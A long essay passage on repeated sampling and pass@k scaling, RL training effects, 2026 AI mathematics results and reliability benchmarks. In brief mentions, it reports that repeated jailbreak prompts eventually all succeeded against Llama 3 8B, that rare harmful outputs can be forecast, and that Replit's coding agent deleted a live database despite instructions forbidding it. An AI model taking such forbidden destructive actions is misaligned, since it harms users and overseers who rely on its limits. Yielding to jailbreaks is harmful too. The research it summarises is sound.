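*Large Language Monkeys* is still the usual starting point for this question, although its models are long out of date. Brown and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, 250 times. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% in at least one of the 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts with DeepSeek solved more problems than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. On CodeContests, the very small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

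The growth often followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts had a predictable effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is odd, because the chance that every attempt at a single task fails should shrink exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than a power law. They confirmed that it does on individual tasks.

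Growth is slower because the average covers tasks that vary widely in difficulty. If every task had *p* = 0.5, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% of tasks unsolved. If *p* is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing all *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), so ten attempts leave 9% unsolved and a hundred leave 1%. Easy tasks are solved early, and those still unsolved are an ever smaller group of very hard ones.

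Schaeffer and colleagues prove that how tasks are distributed within this hard group determines the law. If the density of tasks near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ, and under mild conditions the reverse also holds. With *b* = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the remaining failures. Schaeffer and colleagues also explain why, in tests of how often repeated attempts trick a model into a forbidden answer, success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every prompt in the set eventually worked, and no group of very hard cases slowed the average.

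An evaluator can therefore forecast pass@k by estimating how *p* is distributed over tasks, instead of extending a fitted line. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, this approach cut the error in the exponent roughly tenfold. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that simple line-fitting can predict success rates above 100%, and that earlier distribution-based forecasts were too low for large *k*. Its own method, which makes more attempts at some problems than at others, came closest to the true values.

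### Forecasting outcomes too rare to observe

Some outcomes are so rare that a normal test will probably contain none. An AI company may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate from the small test how the model will behave at the larger scale. They study harmful answers, such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals, but estimating rare successes poses the same statistical problem.

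The method starts from the probability that a given request produces the harmful answer. For one exact piece of text, the model's own token probabilities give this probability directly, so a researcher can measure a one-in-a-million chance without making a million attempts. Different wordings of the same request have very different probabilities, and most of the danger comes from the few wordings with the highest. The method takes the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends their trend using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events.

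The trend is a straight line if one plots the logarithm of the number of requests against −log(−log *p*). Each tenfold increase in requests therefore multiplies −log *p* for the most dangerous request by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −log *p* has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test of the 1,000 requests that recorded only whether harmful answers appeared would very likely have found none.

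Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the data. A tenfold error may be tolerable for a safety decision if the forecast is 1 in 100 million, but it may make a forecast of 1 in 50 useless. The method also depends heavily on which ten requests happen to rank highest, and it assumes that real users write requests like those in the test. That assumption does not hold for a determined opponent who learns from each failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a more efficient way to estimate the probability for each request, but its forecasts for unseen requests rely on the same assumption.

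### Where extrapolation fails

A forecast based on tasks with small success probabilities is unreliable for tasks where *p* is zero. Brown and colleagues gave eight models from the Pythia family, whose training data probably included little code, 10,000 attempts at each CodeContests problem, and none of the models solved any. Sometimes a model fails every attempt because the test is wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed only one problem in a set of school arithmetic questions after 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for that problem was incorrect.

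Extrapolation also fails when randomly sampled attempts repeat the same mistake because they come from the same model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves mathematics problems 27% of the time on average, but Iyengar found that ten attempts per problem solve only 61% of them, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

Adding a different model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Adding Gemma-7B to Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have raised the success rate by 5 points if their failures were unrelated, but it raised the rate by 1.6 points. After 175 coding systems had each tried the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, 26 problems remained unsolved by any of them.

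Even a good forecast of pass@k can mislead if the verifier is imperfect. One set of Iyengar's simulations used a verifier that sometimes passed wrong answers. A power law fitted to 32 attempts per task kept predicting growth after real success had levelled off, and its forecasts for up to 8,192 attempts were off by 7.6 percentage points on average. A forecast that allowed for the verifier's errors was off by 1.9 points. The power law was slightly better at forecasting pass@k alone, which doesn't depend on the verifier.

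### Does today's best of many become tomorrow's single attempt?

A verifier can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at each practice problem, a program checks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This tends to turn peak performance into typical performance. If training only made the kinds of attempts that already succeed more likely, pass@k before training would show roughly how good a single attempt could become afterward, and problems that the model never solves would stay unsolved.

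Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is close to the truth. They compared open models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models, which had not had this training, overtook them when each was allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts per problem. To check whether lucky guesses explained this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school arithmetic problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Wu, Xuan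 and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, similarly found that more questions lost all their verified correct answers after training than gained a first one.

The statistical evidence for this claim is weaker than the graphs suggest. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) re-tested nine public pairs of base and trained models, including four trained models that Yue and colleagues had used. The base model overtook all four on the graphs, but three of these reversals could have been due to chance, and the evidence for the fourth was marginal. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison, because base models tend to give long, rambling answers and a cut-off answer counts as wrong. With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang found real reversals in two models with 1.5 billion parameters. One was 7.6 points ahead of its base on single attempts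 and 2.0 points behind at *k* = 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. The inconclusive results do not rule out real reversals, since Yang estimates that one of the tests had only a 14% chance of confirming one.

Yang's results for individual problems reveal more than the averages. Before training, one base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Performance on hard problems improved on average, but the losses at large *k* came from the 2–3% of problems on which the trained model kept repeating a single wrong answer.

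Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that when each of a model's methods is the only one that can solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 makes at least one problem less likely to be solved. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two methods, one of which always solves 70% of the problems and the other the remaining 30%. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If training makes it choose the more successful method 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 66% but pass@10 falls to about 90%. The loss disappears if one method is at least as good as the others on every problem. The proof also assumes that training cannot add new methods, which is the point the two sides dispute.

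The best evidence that reinforcement learning can expand what an agent is able to solve comes from tasks with several dependent steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on 200 questions. They then tested it on 100 others such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", where the agent must find the director before it can search for the nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved five that the base model never solved, and failed to solve one that the base model did. On pure mathematics, which the training did not cover, there were three problems that only the trained agent solved and three that only the base model solved.

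Five gains against one loss is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 22% of the time. The five "new" questions may also be ones the base model could already solve occasionally, since a model that fails 64 times in a row can still have a success probability of more than 4%. A comparison with another copy of the model, trained to imitate worked examples of the same 200 questions, gives stronger evidence. The agent trained by reinforcement solved nine questions that the imitator never solved, and the imitator solved only one that the agent did not.

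Other experiments suggest that a model can learn to solve a problem without first solving it by chance, provided it has the component skills. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studied a search puzzle on which every attempt failed, so training had nothing to reinforce. When easier versions were mixed in, the model learned skills that carried over to the hard version. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that a base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although losses on other problems increasingly cancelled the gain.

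How much the model must know beforehand is still unclear. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has separately, with an advantage that persists at large *k*. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had the separate skills but had seen no examples of combining them did not improve. A few two-part examples were enough for training to extend the ability to longer chains. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reasonably concludes that success may depend both on which component skills are present and on whether the model ever produces a complete solution.

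Milletarì and Kundu write that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds the performance achievable after training", and these experiments support this. Yang's two competition problems had the same observed success rate before training but opposite outcomes after it, so the rate did not predict the result. The search puzzle had no successes at the start and still became solvable, so the rate did not set a limit either. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training, the observed success rate rose on 291 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Only 164 of the changes were clearly larger than chance. A regulator can use today's pass@k to find likely candidates for tasks that next year's models will solve on a single attempt, but the list will include some tasks that models never come to solve that way and omit some that they do.

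## Why rare outstanding results can matter more than average ones

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the spacing of the prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) observes that mathematics is cumulative, so a theorem, once proved, stays proved. The models don't need to prove the Riemann hypothesis again. If they had failed a thousand times first, mathematicians would still have the same theorem, though it would have taken more effort.

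Payroll, by contrast, requires reliability. An accountant who handles one month brilliantly and botches the next eleven is useless. Whether a rare success gives its owner much power depends on four premises, and an activity can satisfy some of them but not others.

### The argument premise by premise

1. Recognition: the actor can tell a success from a failure.
2. Copying: the actor can keep a success and use it again without repeating the feat.
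3. Cheap failure: a failed attempt does little harm beyond its own cost.
4. Affordability: the actor can pay for enough attempts to make a success likely.

If all four conditions hold, the actor's power in that activity depends on its best result, and its average result matters only because it affects the price. The actor might be a company, a government or a criminal who subscribes to an AI service.

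Recognizing a success requires a good verifier, since a weak one can let through as many wrong answers as right ones. The best result can matter more than the average only if it can be copied. Otherwise, a system's value is proportional to its average performance. Suppose the system succeeds on 1% of attempts and its owner has a thousand occasions to use a success. If every occasion needs a fresh attempt, the owner gets about ten successes. If the first success can be reused on all later occasions, it arrives after about a hundred attempts on average, leaving about nine hundred occasions on which to use it.

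The other two premises are about price. An owner who keeps trying until the first success makes 1/*p* attempts on average, and all but one of them fail. If each attempt costs *c* to make and check, and each failure does further damage *d*, one success costs on average

*c*/*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)/*p*

With *p* = 1%, *c* = $300 and harmless failures, the expected cost of one success is $30,000. If each failure also does $10,000 of damage, the cost rises to about $1 million. Under the same conditions, a system with *p* = 50% would cost only $10,600 per success. Damage from failures therefore adds far more to the cost of rare successes than common ones, because more failures occur for each rare success.

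These are averages. An owner who wants a 95% chance of a rare success should budget for about three times as many attempts.

### A proof, a software flaw, a molecule and a negotiation

The premises hold to very different degrees in the four cases below.

| | Mathematical proof | Software flaw | Biological design | One-off negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Yes, with a proof checker | Usually, by testing on a private copy | Only after laboratory work | Poor, even in hindsight |
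| Copying | Yes, for good | Until someone fixes the flaw | Yes, if others can manufacture it | Hardly at all |
| Cheap failure | Yes | Yes in the search, often no in an attack | Partly: each failure uses up materials and weeks | No |
| Affordability | Often | Often | Depends on laboratory capacity | One attempt |

Mathematics comes closest to satisfying all four. Adamczewski and Bloom recount in *FrontierMath Erdős* that in July 2026 Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed, and anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample because it is just a set of formulas.

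Even with a proof checker, it can be unclear whether a result solves the original problem, because the problem must first be translated from words into symbols. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose agent searched for proofs of 353 formal statements. These came from problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. The agent settled nine statements, which belonged to seven problems, but only four of those problems were then unambiguously closed. One problem used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third remains open. The proof checker made no mistake, but people still had to decide which meaning Erdős had intended.

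Someone looking for a flaw in a program can repeatedly attack a copy on a private machine without alerting anyone. If the attack gets in, the flaw is real. An attacker can then exploit one flaw in a widely used program on every computer that runs it, until each owner installs a fix. Searching can still be expensive. Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens in a search for weaknesses in cryptography, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. Calculating a hit rate would also require the number of searches that found nothing.

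A working biological design, such as an enzyme that breaks down plastic, can be as easy to copy as a proof, but finding out which designs work takes laboratory tests. Suppose one design in a hundred works and a laboratory can test twenty a month. The first success takes five months on average, and reaching a 95% chance of at least one takes about fifteen. A model that doubles the share of working designs halves the wait, while one that only generates more designs, even ten thousand overnight, doesn't shorten it. So when tests are scarce, the quality of the typical design matters again, and the relevant peak is the best of the twenty or hundred designs that can be tested, not the best of the ten thousand generated.

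The negotiation meets almost none of these conditions. An AI adviser could draft a thousand opening offers, but only the other side's reaction would show which was good, and making an offer changes what the other side will accept next. A simulated opponent would be only a weak verifier. Copying a success also helps little, because the next negotiation involves different people, or the same people, who remember the last one. Anyone hiring an AI negotiator should therefore ask about its typical and worst performance rather than its best.

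### Activities that the best attempt decides

In a 2023 essay, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni called science a "strong-link" problem, meaning that the overall result depends on the quality of the best work and the bad work hardly matters. He contrasted it with "weak-link" problems such as food safety, where the worst item decides the outcome.

The two kinds of activity benefit from opposite qualities in a system. Suppose the results of two systems follow bell curves, with a steady system averaging 70 points with a standard deviation of 5 and an erratic one averaging 50 with a standard deviation of 20. In a hundred attempts, the steady system's results will range from about 57 to 83, and the erratic system's from about 0 to 100. A mathematician with a proof checker should choose the erratic system, and a restaurant kitchen should choose the steady one.

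Mastroianni's claim about science depends, more than it may seem to, on readers being able to find the good papers and ignore the bad ones. If a clinic acts on a false result about a drug, what happens to its patients depends on the worst paper. In many projects, whether the best or the worst result matters most also changes along the way. Discovering a medicine depends on the best candidate, but manufacturing it safely depends on the worst batch.

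Human creators seem to have always had low hit rates. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton studied the careers of composers and scientists and found that a creator's number of hits rises roughly in proportion to total output. On average, the share of works that succeed stays about the same through a career, so the years with the most hits tend also to have the most failures. Simonton called this the equal-odds rule.

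The rule is a loose tendency, and it compares hits with finished works, which leaves out everything the creator abandoned. It also describes people who attempt many *different* things, so it gives no reason to expect much from attempting the same thing repeatedly. The 2026 evidence on AI in mathematics suggests that this distinction matters.

### Hit rates in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 research problems an unreleased model had attempted (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63% of the 372 problems in full and special cases of another 27%, and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. The success rate was therefore about 9% of attempted problems if every result counts, 6% for full solutions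 and 4% for problems with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000. This average covers only successes. If failures cost the same, the 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the successes generally did not require many retries.

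A second denominator comes from the research group Epoch AI, which published a list of 68 open conjectures and the rules for attempting them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

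These scores are probably too low as a measure of mathematical ability because the proofs must be written in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI result on distances between points in the plane. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a known theorem that Lean's library lacked.

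First Proof (2026), a non-profit project, tests AI on easier problems. Its ten problems came from current research, and each had a known solution of at most twelve pages. The AI systems answered with no human input, and thirty experts graded the answers in October 2026.

| Trial | Problems tried | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | about 234 in full, with some result on 372 | very roughly $100–$1,000 per result, excluding failures |
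| Epoch AI's list, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | about $20,000 in all |
| Epoch AI's list, GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 | 5 | over $220,000 in all |
| Epoch AI's list, Claude Fable 5.1, one attempt each | 68 | 0 | about $20,000 in all |
| First Proof, GPT-6 Astra alone | 10 | 7 | $36 in all |
| First Proof, ProofCouncil (software built around GPT-6 Astra) | 10 | 9 | $1,888 in all |

Adamczewski and Bloom also report every repeated attempt that GPT-6 Astra made at the Erdős conjectures, with varying budgets and software. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the others, with two to five attempts at each.

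So success was rare across problems but much less rare across repeated attempts at the problems the model solved. Ten of the fourteen successes came from two conjectures that it solved every time. Those successes were hardly lucky, though it was surprising which of the 68 conjectures they came from. The two conjectures that the model solved once in three attempts look more like the rare successes the argument is about. Some of the unsolved conjectures may be similar, since two to five attempts are too few to rule that out.

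Almost all the money went on failed attempts. The fourteen successful ones cost between $47 and $1,384 each and about $4,600 together, roughly 2% of the total. The first pass through the list cost about $20,000 and produced the two solutions that counted, plus a third that cost $405 and so exceeded the $300 limit. The remaining $200,000 or so added only two more conjectures, though some of it went on solving the same conjectures again. On this evidence, an actor with a fixed budget and many worthwhile problems should probably try each once before trying any of them five times, which is also how Simonton's creators got their hits.

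First Proof found a similar pattern at much lower prices. Spending more can raise peak performance, but the last few successes cost the most. GPT-6 Astra by itself cost about $5 per solved problem, while ProofCouncil solved two more at over $900 each.

### Is success still rare?

For short research problems with known solutions, rare outstanding results don't matter more than average ones. Solving seven out of ten for $36 is typical performance that many experts would envy, and each of the ten was solved by at least one system.

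For notable open problems, success rates in these trials are still in single-digit percentages, and about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI tried yielded no result. But a low success rate across thousands of problems gives hundreds of solutions. OpenAI reported in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, that a model it had begun training on 28 August had already resolved more than a hundred long-standing problems. A paper in the October release, two weeks later, proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have lain. This was a historic advance, but a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis overtook it within seven weeks.

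A 6% success rate is low compared with an imagined system that solves everything, but the natural comparison is the human rate, which is very low. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about a hundred years, which means that mathematicians resolve about 0.7% of the open ones each year. If OpenAI's 4,000 problems had been like those conjectures, people would have resolved about 28 of them in a year, so 234 full solutions amount to more than eight years' work. This comparison is loose, because AI Impacts warns of biases in its data, which come from conjectures listed on Wikipedia, and because OpenAI's list surely contained many lesser problems that people would have solved sooner if they had tried.

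None of this carries over to ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of those newer models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Objections

Companies publicise their successes but not their failures, as the mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator." OpenAI's results on ten problems in August show how much the missing denominator matters. Willison noticed at once that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the number was about 500, which would mean a success rate of about 2%. Understanding AI, a newsletter, guessed that the rate was at most 1% to 5% and mentioned that an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown,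 had acknowledged failures on other problems.

The cost is also unclear. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000. That seems to be the total for all ten, but Willison took it as the cost of each. If the rumour of 500 attempts is right and failures cost as much as successes, then the cost per solution, including failures, was $10,000 if the $2,000 covered all ten and $100,000 if it covered only one. The true figure may be higher, because failed attempts tend to run until the budget is spent.

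Some early successes also look less impressive on inspection. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped change the status of about a hundred Erdős problems to solved, mostly by finding solutions already in the literature. Human progress can be overstated in the same way. Quanta Magazine (2026) counts 111 Erdős problems whose status changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years before.

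Unreported failures are a good reason to distrust forecasts based on announcements. They weaken the argument about power less, because an actor that hides its failures still has its successes. But without the total number of attempts, readers can't tell how much a success cost or how many other actors could afford to do the same.

Another doubt is how much of the success is due to the AI. People chose the problems and often steered the search. In an earlier round of First Proof, when OpenAI submitted its own answers, its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, and for some problems they used their judgment to pick the best of a few attempts. In later trials, Epoch AI and First Proof let the systems work alone under rules set beforehand, which mostly resolves the doubt about steering.

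Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. A system that solves 6% of 4,000 well-chosen questions might still do far worse on questions it chose itself. This is a serious concern when judging whether an AI *by itself* exceeds mathematicians. It matters less for the question of power, because laboratories and governments employ people who know which questions to ask, though a lone amateur would get less from the same model.

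It also takes time to benefit from a success after recognising it. On 26 October OpenAI released three more major results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. The mathematicians advising the company on its earlier release had called that release the beginning of human understanding of the work. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for understanding, and that a machine that supplies only the proof has weakened the proxy.

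How much this delays the actor depends on what the actor wants. Someone who needs a faster algorithm can run it right away without understanding why it works, but a new theory has to be read by experts, who read slowly, so beyond a certain point extra successes only add to what they have yet to read. Software flaws are dangerous for the same reason, because a defender has to write a fix and persuade users to install it, while attackers can use the flaw as soon as they have a working exploit.

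Delays also arise when successes build on one another. The October results include a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would break it. If each of three such proofs had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be only 73%. A proof checker makes it safe to build on earlier results.

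The objection with the most force is that in some undertakings a single visible failure ends the game. A burglar who sets off the alarm doesn't get a second try, and neither does a diplomat caught in a lie. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt gives the actor away with probability *q*. If the actor retries after every unnoticed failure, the chance of ever succeeding is

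*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

With *p* = 10%, the chance of succeeding before a failure shows is 10% if every failure shows, 18% if half do, and 92% if one in a hundred does. When every failure shows, unlimited attempts are no better than one. A high peak is therefore very useful to an actor who can fail in private, but almost useless otherwise.

Many actors can keep most of their failures private. An intruder can search for a flaw on a copy of the target's software and attack the real system only with a method that has already worked on the copy. Only the best of thousands of attempts matters during the search, but the break-in still depends on how reliably that attack works on a machine the intruder has never seen.

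## When consistency and worst-case performance decide

In much professional work, nobody can pick the best of a thousand attempts. An airline passenger, for example, needs the one flight they are on to land safely. People who think reliability should decide whether an AI exceeds human experts argue that an expert is someone others can depend on. They add that many expert tasks allow only one try, and that on some of them a single bad failure does more harm than many successes do good. They conclude that a system that is brilliant on some attempts and hopeless on others has not matched an expert, however good its best work is.

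### Testing the argument

Dependability is more central to expertise in some professions than in others. Patients choose a surgeon by how their own operation is likely to go, while mathematicians admire one another for their best theorems and don't hold failed ideas against anyone. But mathematicians still expect a colleague who announces a proof to be right. An AI that solves one problem in ten could meet that expectation if it reported its failures, but not if it confidently presented wrong proofs for the rest.

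When a task allows only one attempt, the right measure of a system is its typical performance, meaning its chance of success on that attempt, rather than its consistency. Given a thousand different tasks, a system with an even chance on each will complete about 500, and so will one that can do only half of them but never fails on those. The second system is still worth more to an employer, who can learn which tasks it fails and give those to somebody else. Consistency also matters in jobs that are ruined if any part goes wrong.

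The more harm a failure does, the more reliable a system must be to be worth using. If a failure does *L* times as much harm as a success does good, using the system is worthwhile on average only when its success rate *p* is above *L*/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 99, the success rate must exceed 99%. At 98%, the average net harm per task is about equal to the benefit of one success. At 99.5%, the average net benefit per task is half the benefit of one success. These two success rates are too close for a single pass through a typical benchmark to distinguish.

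Serious failures do happen. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports on ShellBench, a November 2026 test of twelve models on a hundred chores such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished 62.5% of the chores, and 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety check. Some tasks contained planted malicious instructions, so the 15.7% rate does not represent ordinary use, and many of these failures may have done little harm.

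The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers in fields where failures are catastrophic therefore also study how a system can fail. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission models thousands of possible failures in a reactor. Nobody can yet draw up a comparable list for a language model.

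Human experts, including surgeons, make mistakes too, so an AI's failure rate should be compared with the human rate for the same work rather than with perfection. But equal rates would not always mean equal risk. Different doctors make different mistakes, so a patient can ask for a second opinion. If a million people consult the same model, they all face the same blind spots, and asking another copy may not help. Employers have also had a long time to learn where people make mistakes, and have added checklists and second signatures to catch them.

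The argument still supports a narrower claim, that a system has not matched the experts in a job if, under the job's conditions, its damaging failures are more frequent or harder to contain than theirs. High general capability does not guarantee a match; the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of overall capability were among those that fell short of Epoch's standard for employees in Hong's test.

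### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an exam that tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. It has 544 prompts in 20 categories, such as counting objects and following formatting instructions. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants.

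Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. On the strictest measure, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The models could not search the web or run code.

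Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and with retries they solved every family. When every attempt at every variant had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

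Part of this drop is expected when sixteen answers must be correct instead of one. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all sixteen right in only about 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. Its errors must therefore cluster, with all of them in about ten of the 136 families. A user who knew which kinds of question those were could avoid them and have a very dependable system for the rest.

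Reliability needs to be measured separately unless a model's error rate is very low. A common objection is that a capable enough system will be reliable anyway, which is true in the limit. By the same arithmetic, the share of families with any error is at most sixteen times the error rate on single answers, so a model that was wrong once in a thousand answers would get at least 98.4% of families entirely right. But at an error rate of 2%, up to 32% of families could contain a mistake, and at 3%, up to 48% could. Only a test can show how many do.

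Mistakes in perceiving an image made up 73% of wrong answers. The two largest groups, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Part of this concentration arises because 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, but a wrong answer was still at least about twice as likely on a prompt with an image as on one without. A model that has misread an image will go on reasoning from the wrong facts, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

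### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues chose the seed questions partly because models had failed them. Between May and June 2026, they asked five then-current models each candidate question four times and kept a question only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, that ordinary people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure would look absurd. Of the 321 seeds that passed, 136 became families in the final exam.

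The first of these filters strongly favours questions that models find difficult. Suppose the five models each answer a question correctly 99.9% of the time. The chance of at least one error in twenty answers is about 2%, so the filter would discard nearly all such questions. If the models are right 95% of the time, the chance is 64%, which makes the question about 32 times as likely to be included. The best models are therefore surely more dependable on everyday questions than the score of 85.8% suggests.

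A second filter favoured people, because according to Faisal, every seed question in the exam was one that at least three of four human raters had answered correctly. Even on these questions, selected because machines had failed them and people had not, the best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt, while the raters averaged 90.8%.

The 85.8% cannot show that the best models are less consistent than people, because there is no human score for all sixteen answers to compare it with. The raters' figure covers only single attempts. If a person had a 90.8% chance on each answer and made errors at random, they would get all sixteen right only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do much better, because some questions are harder for them than others and because they take more care when an error matters.

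The selection may also affect comparisons between companies. Of the five models used to pick the questions, two were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Questions that exploit a weakness typical of Google's or Anthropic's models therefore had two chances to be noticed, which may have given OpenAI's newer models a slight advantage. None of those newer models were used in the selection, so the exam may also miss mistakes that only they make. Google DeepMind is running a public competition until 15 December to collect questions that current models still get wrong.

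The exam does show that retries almost completely hide a model's elementary mistakes. How much those mistakes matter in an expert's job depends on how often the work involves the inputs that cause them. For example, people who read engineering drawings trace paths through pictures all day, while contract analysts may never need to.

### Princeton's measures of reliability

Kelly and colleagues looked at single questions, while Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied agents that take actions. Rabanser's group asked how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and similar industries judge whether a system is safe to rely on. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics.

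| Dimension | What the metrics record |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, involve the same kinds of action, follow the same order and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
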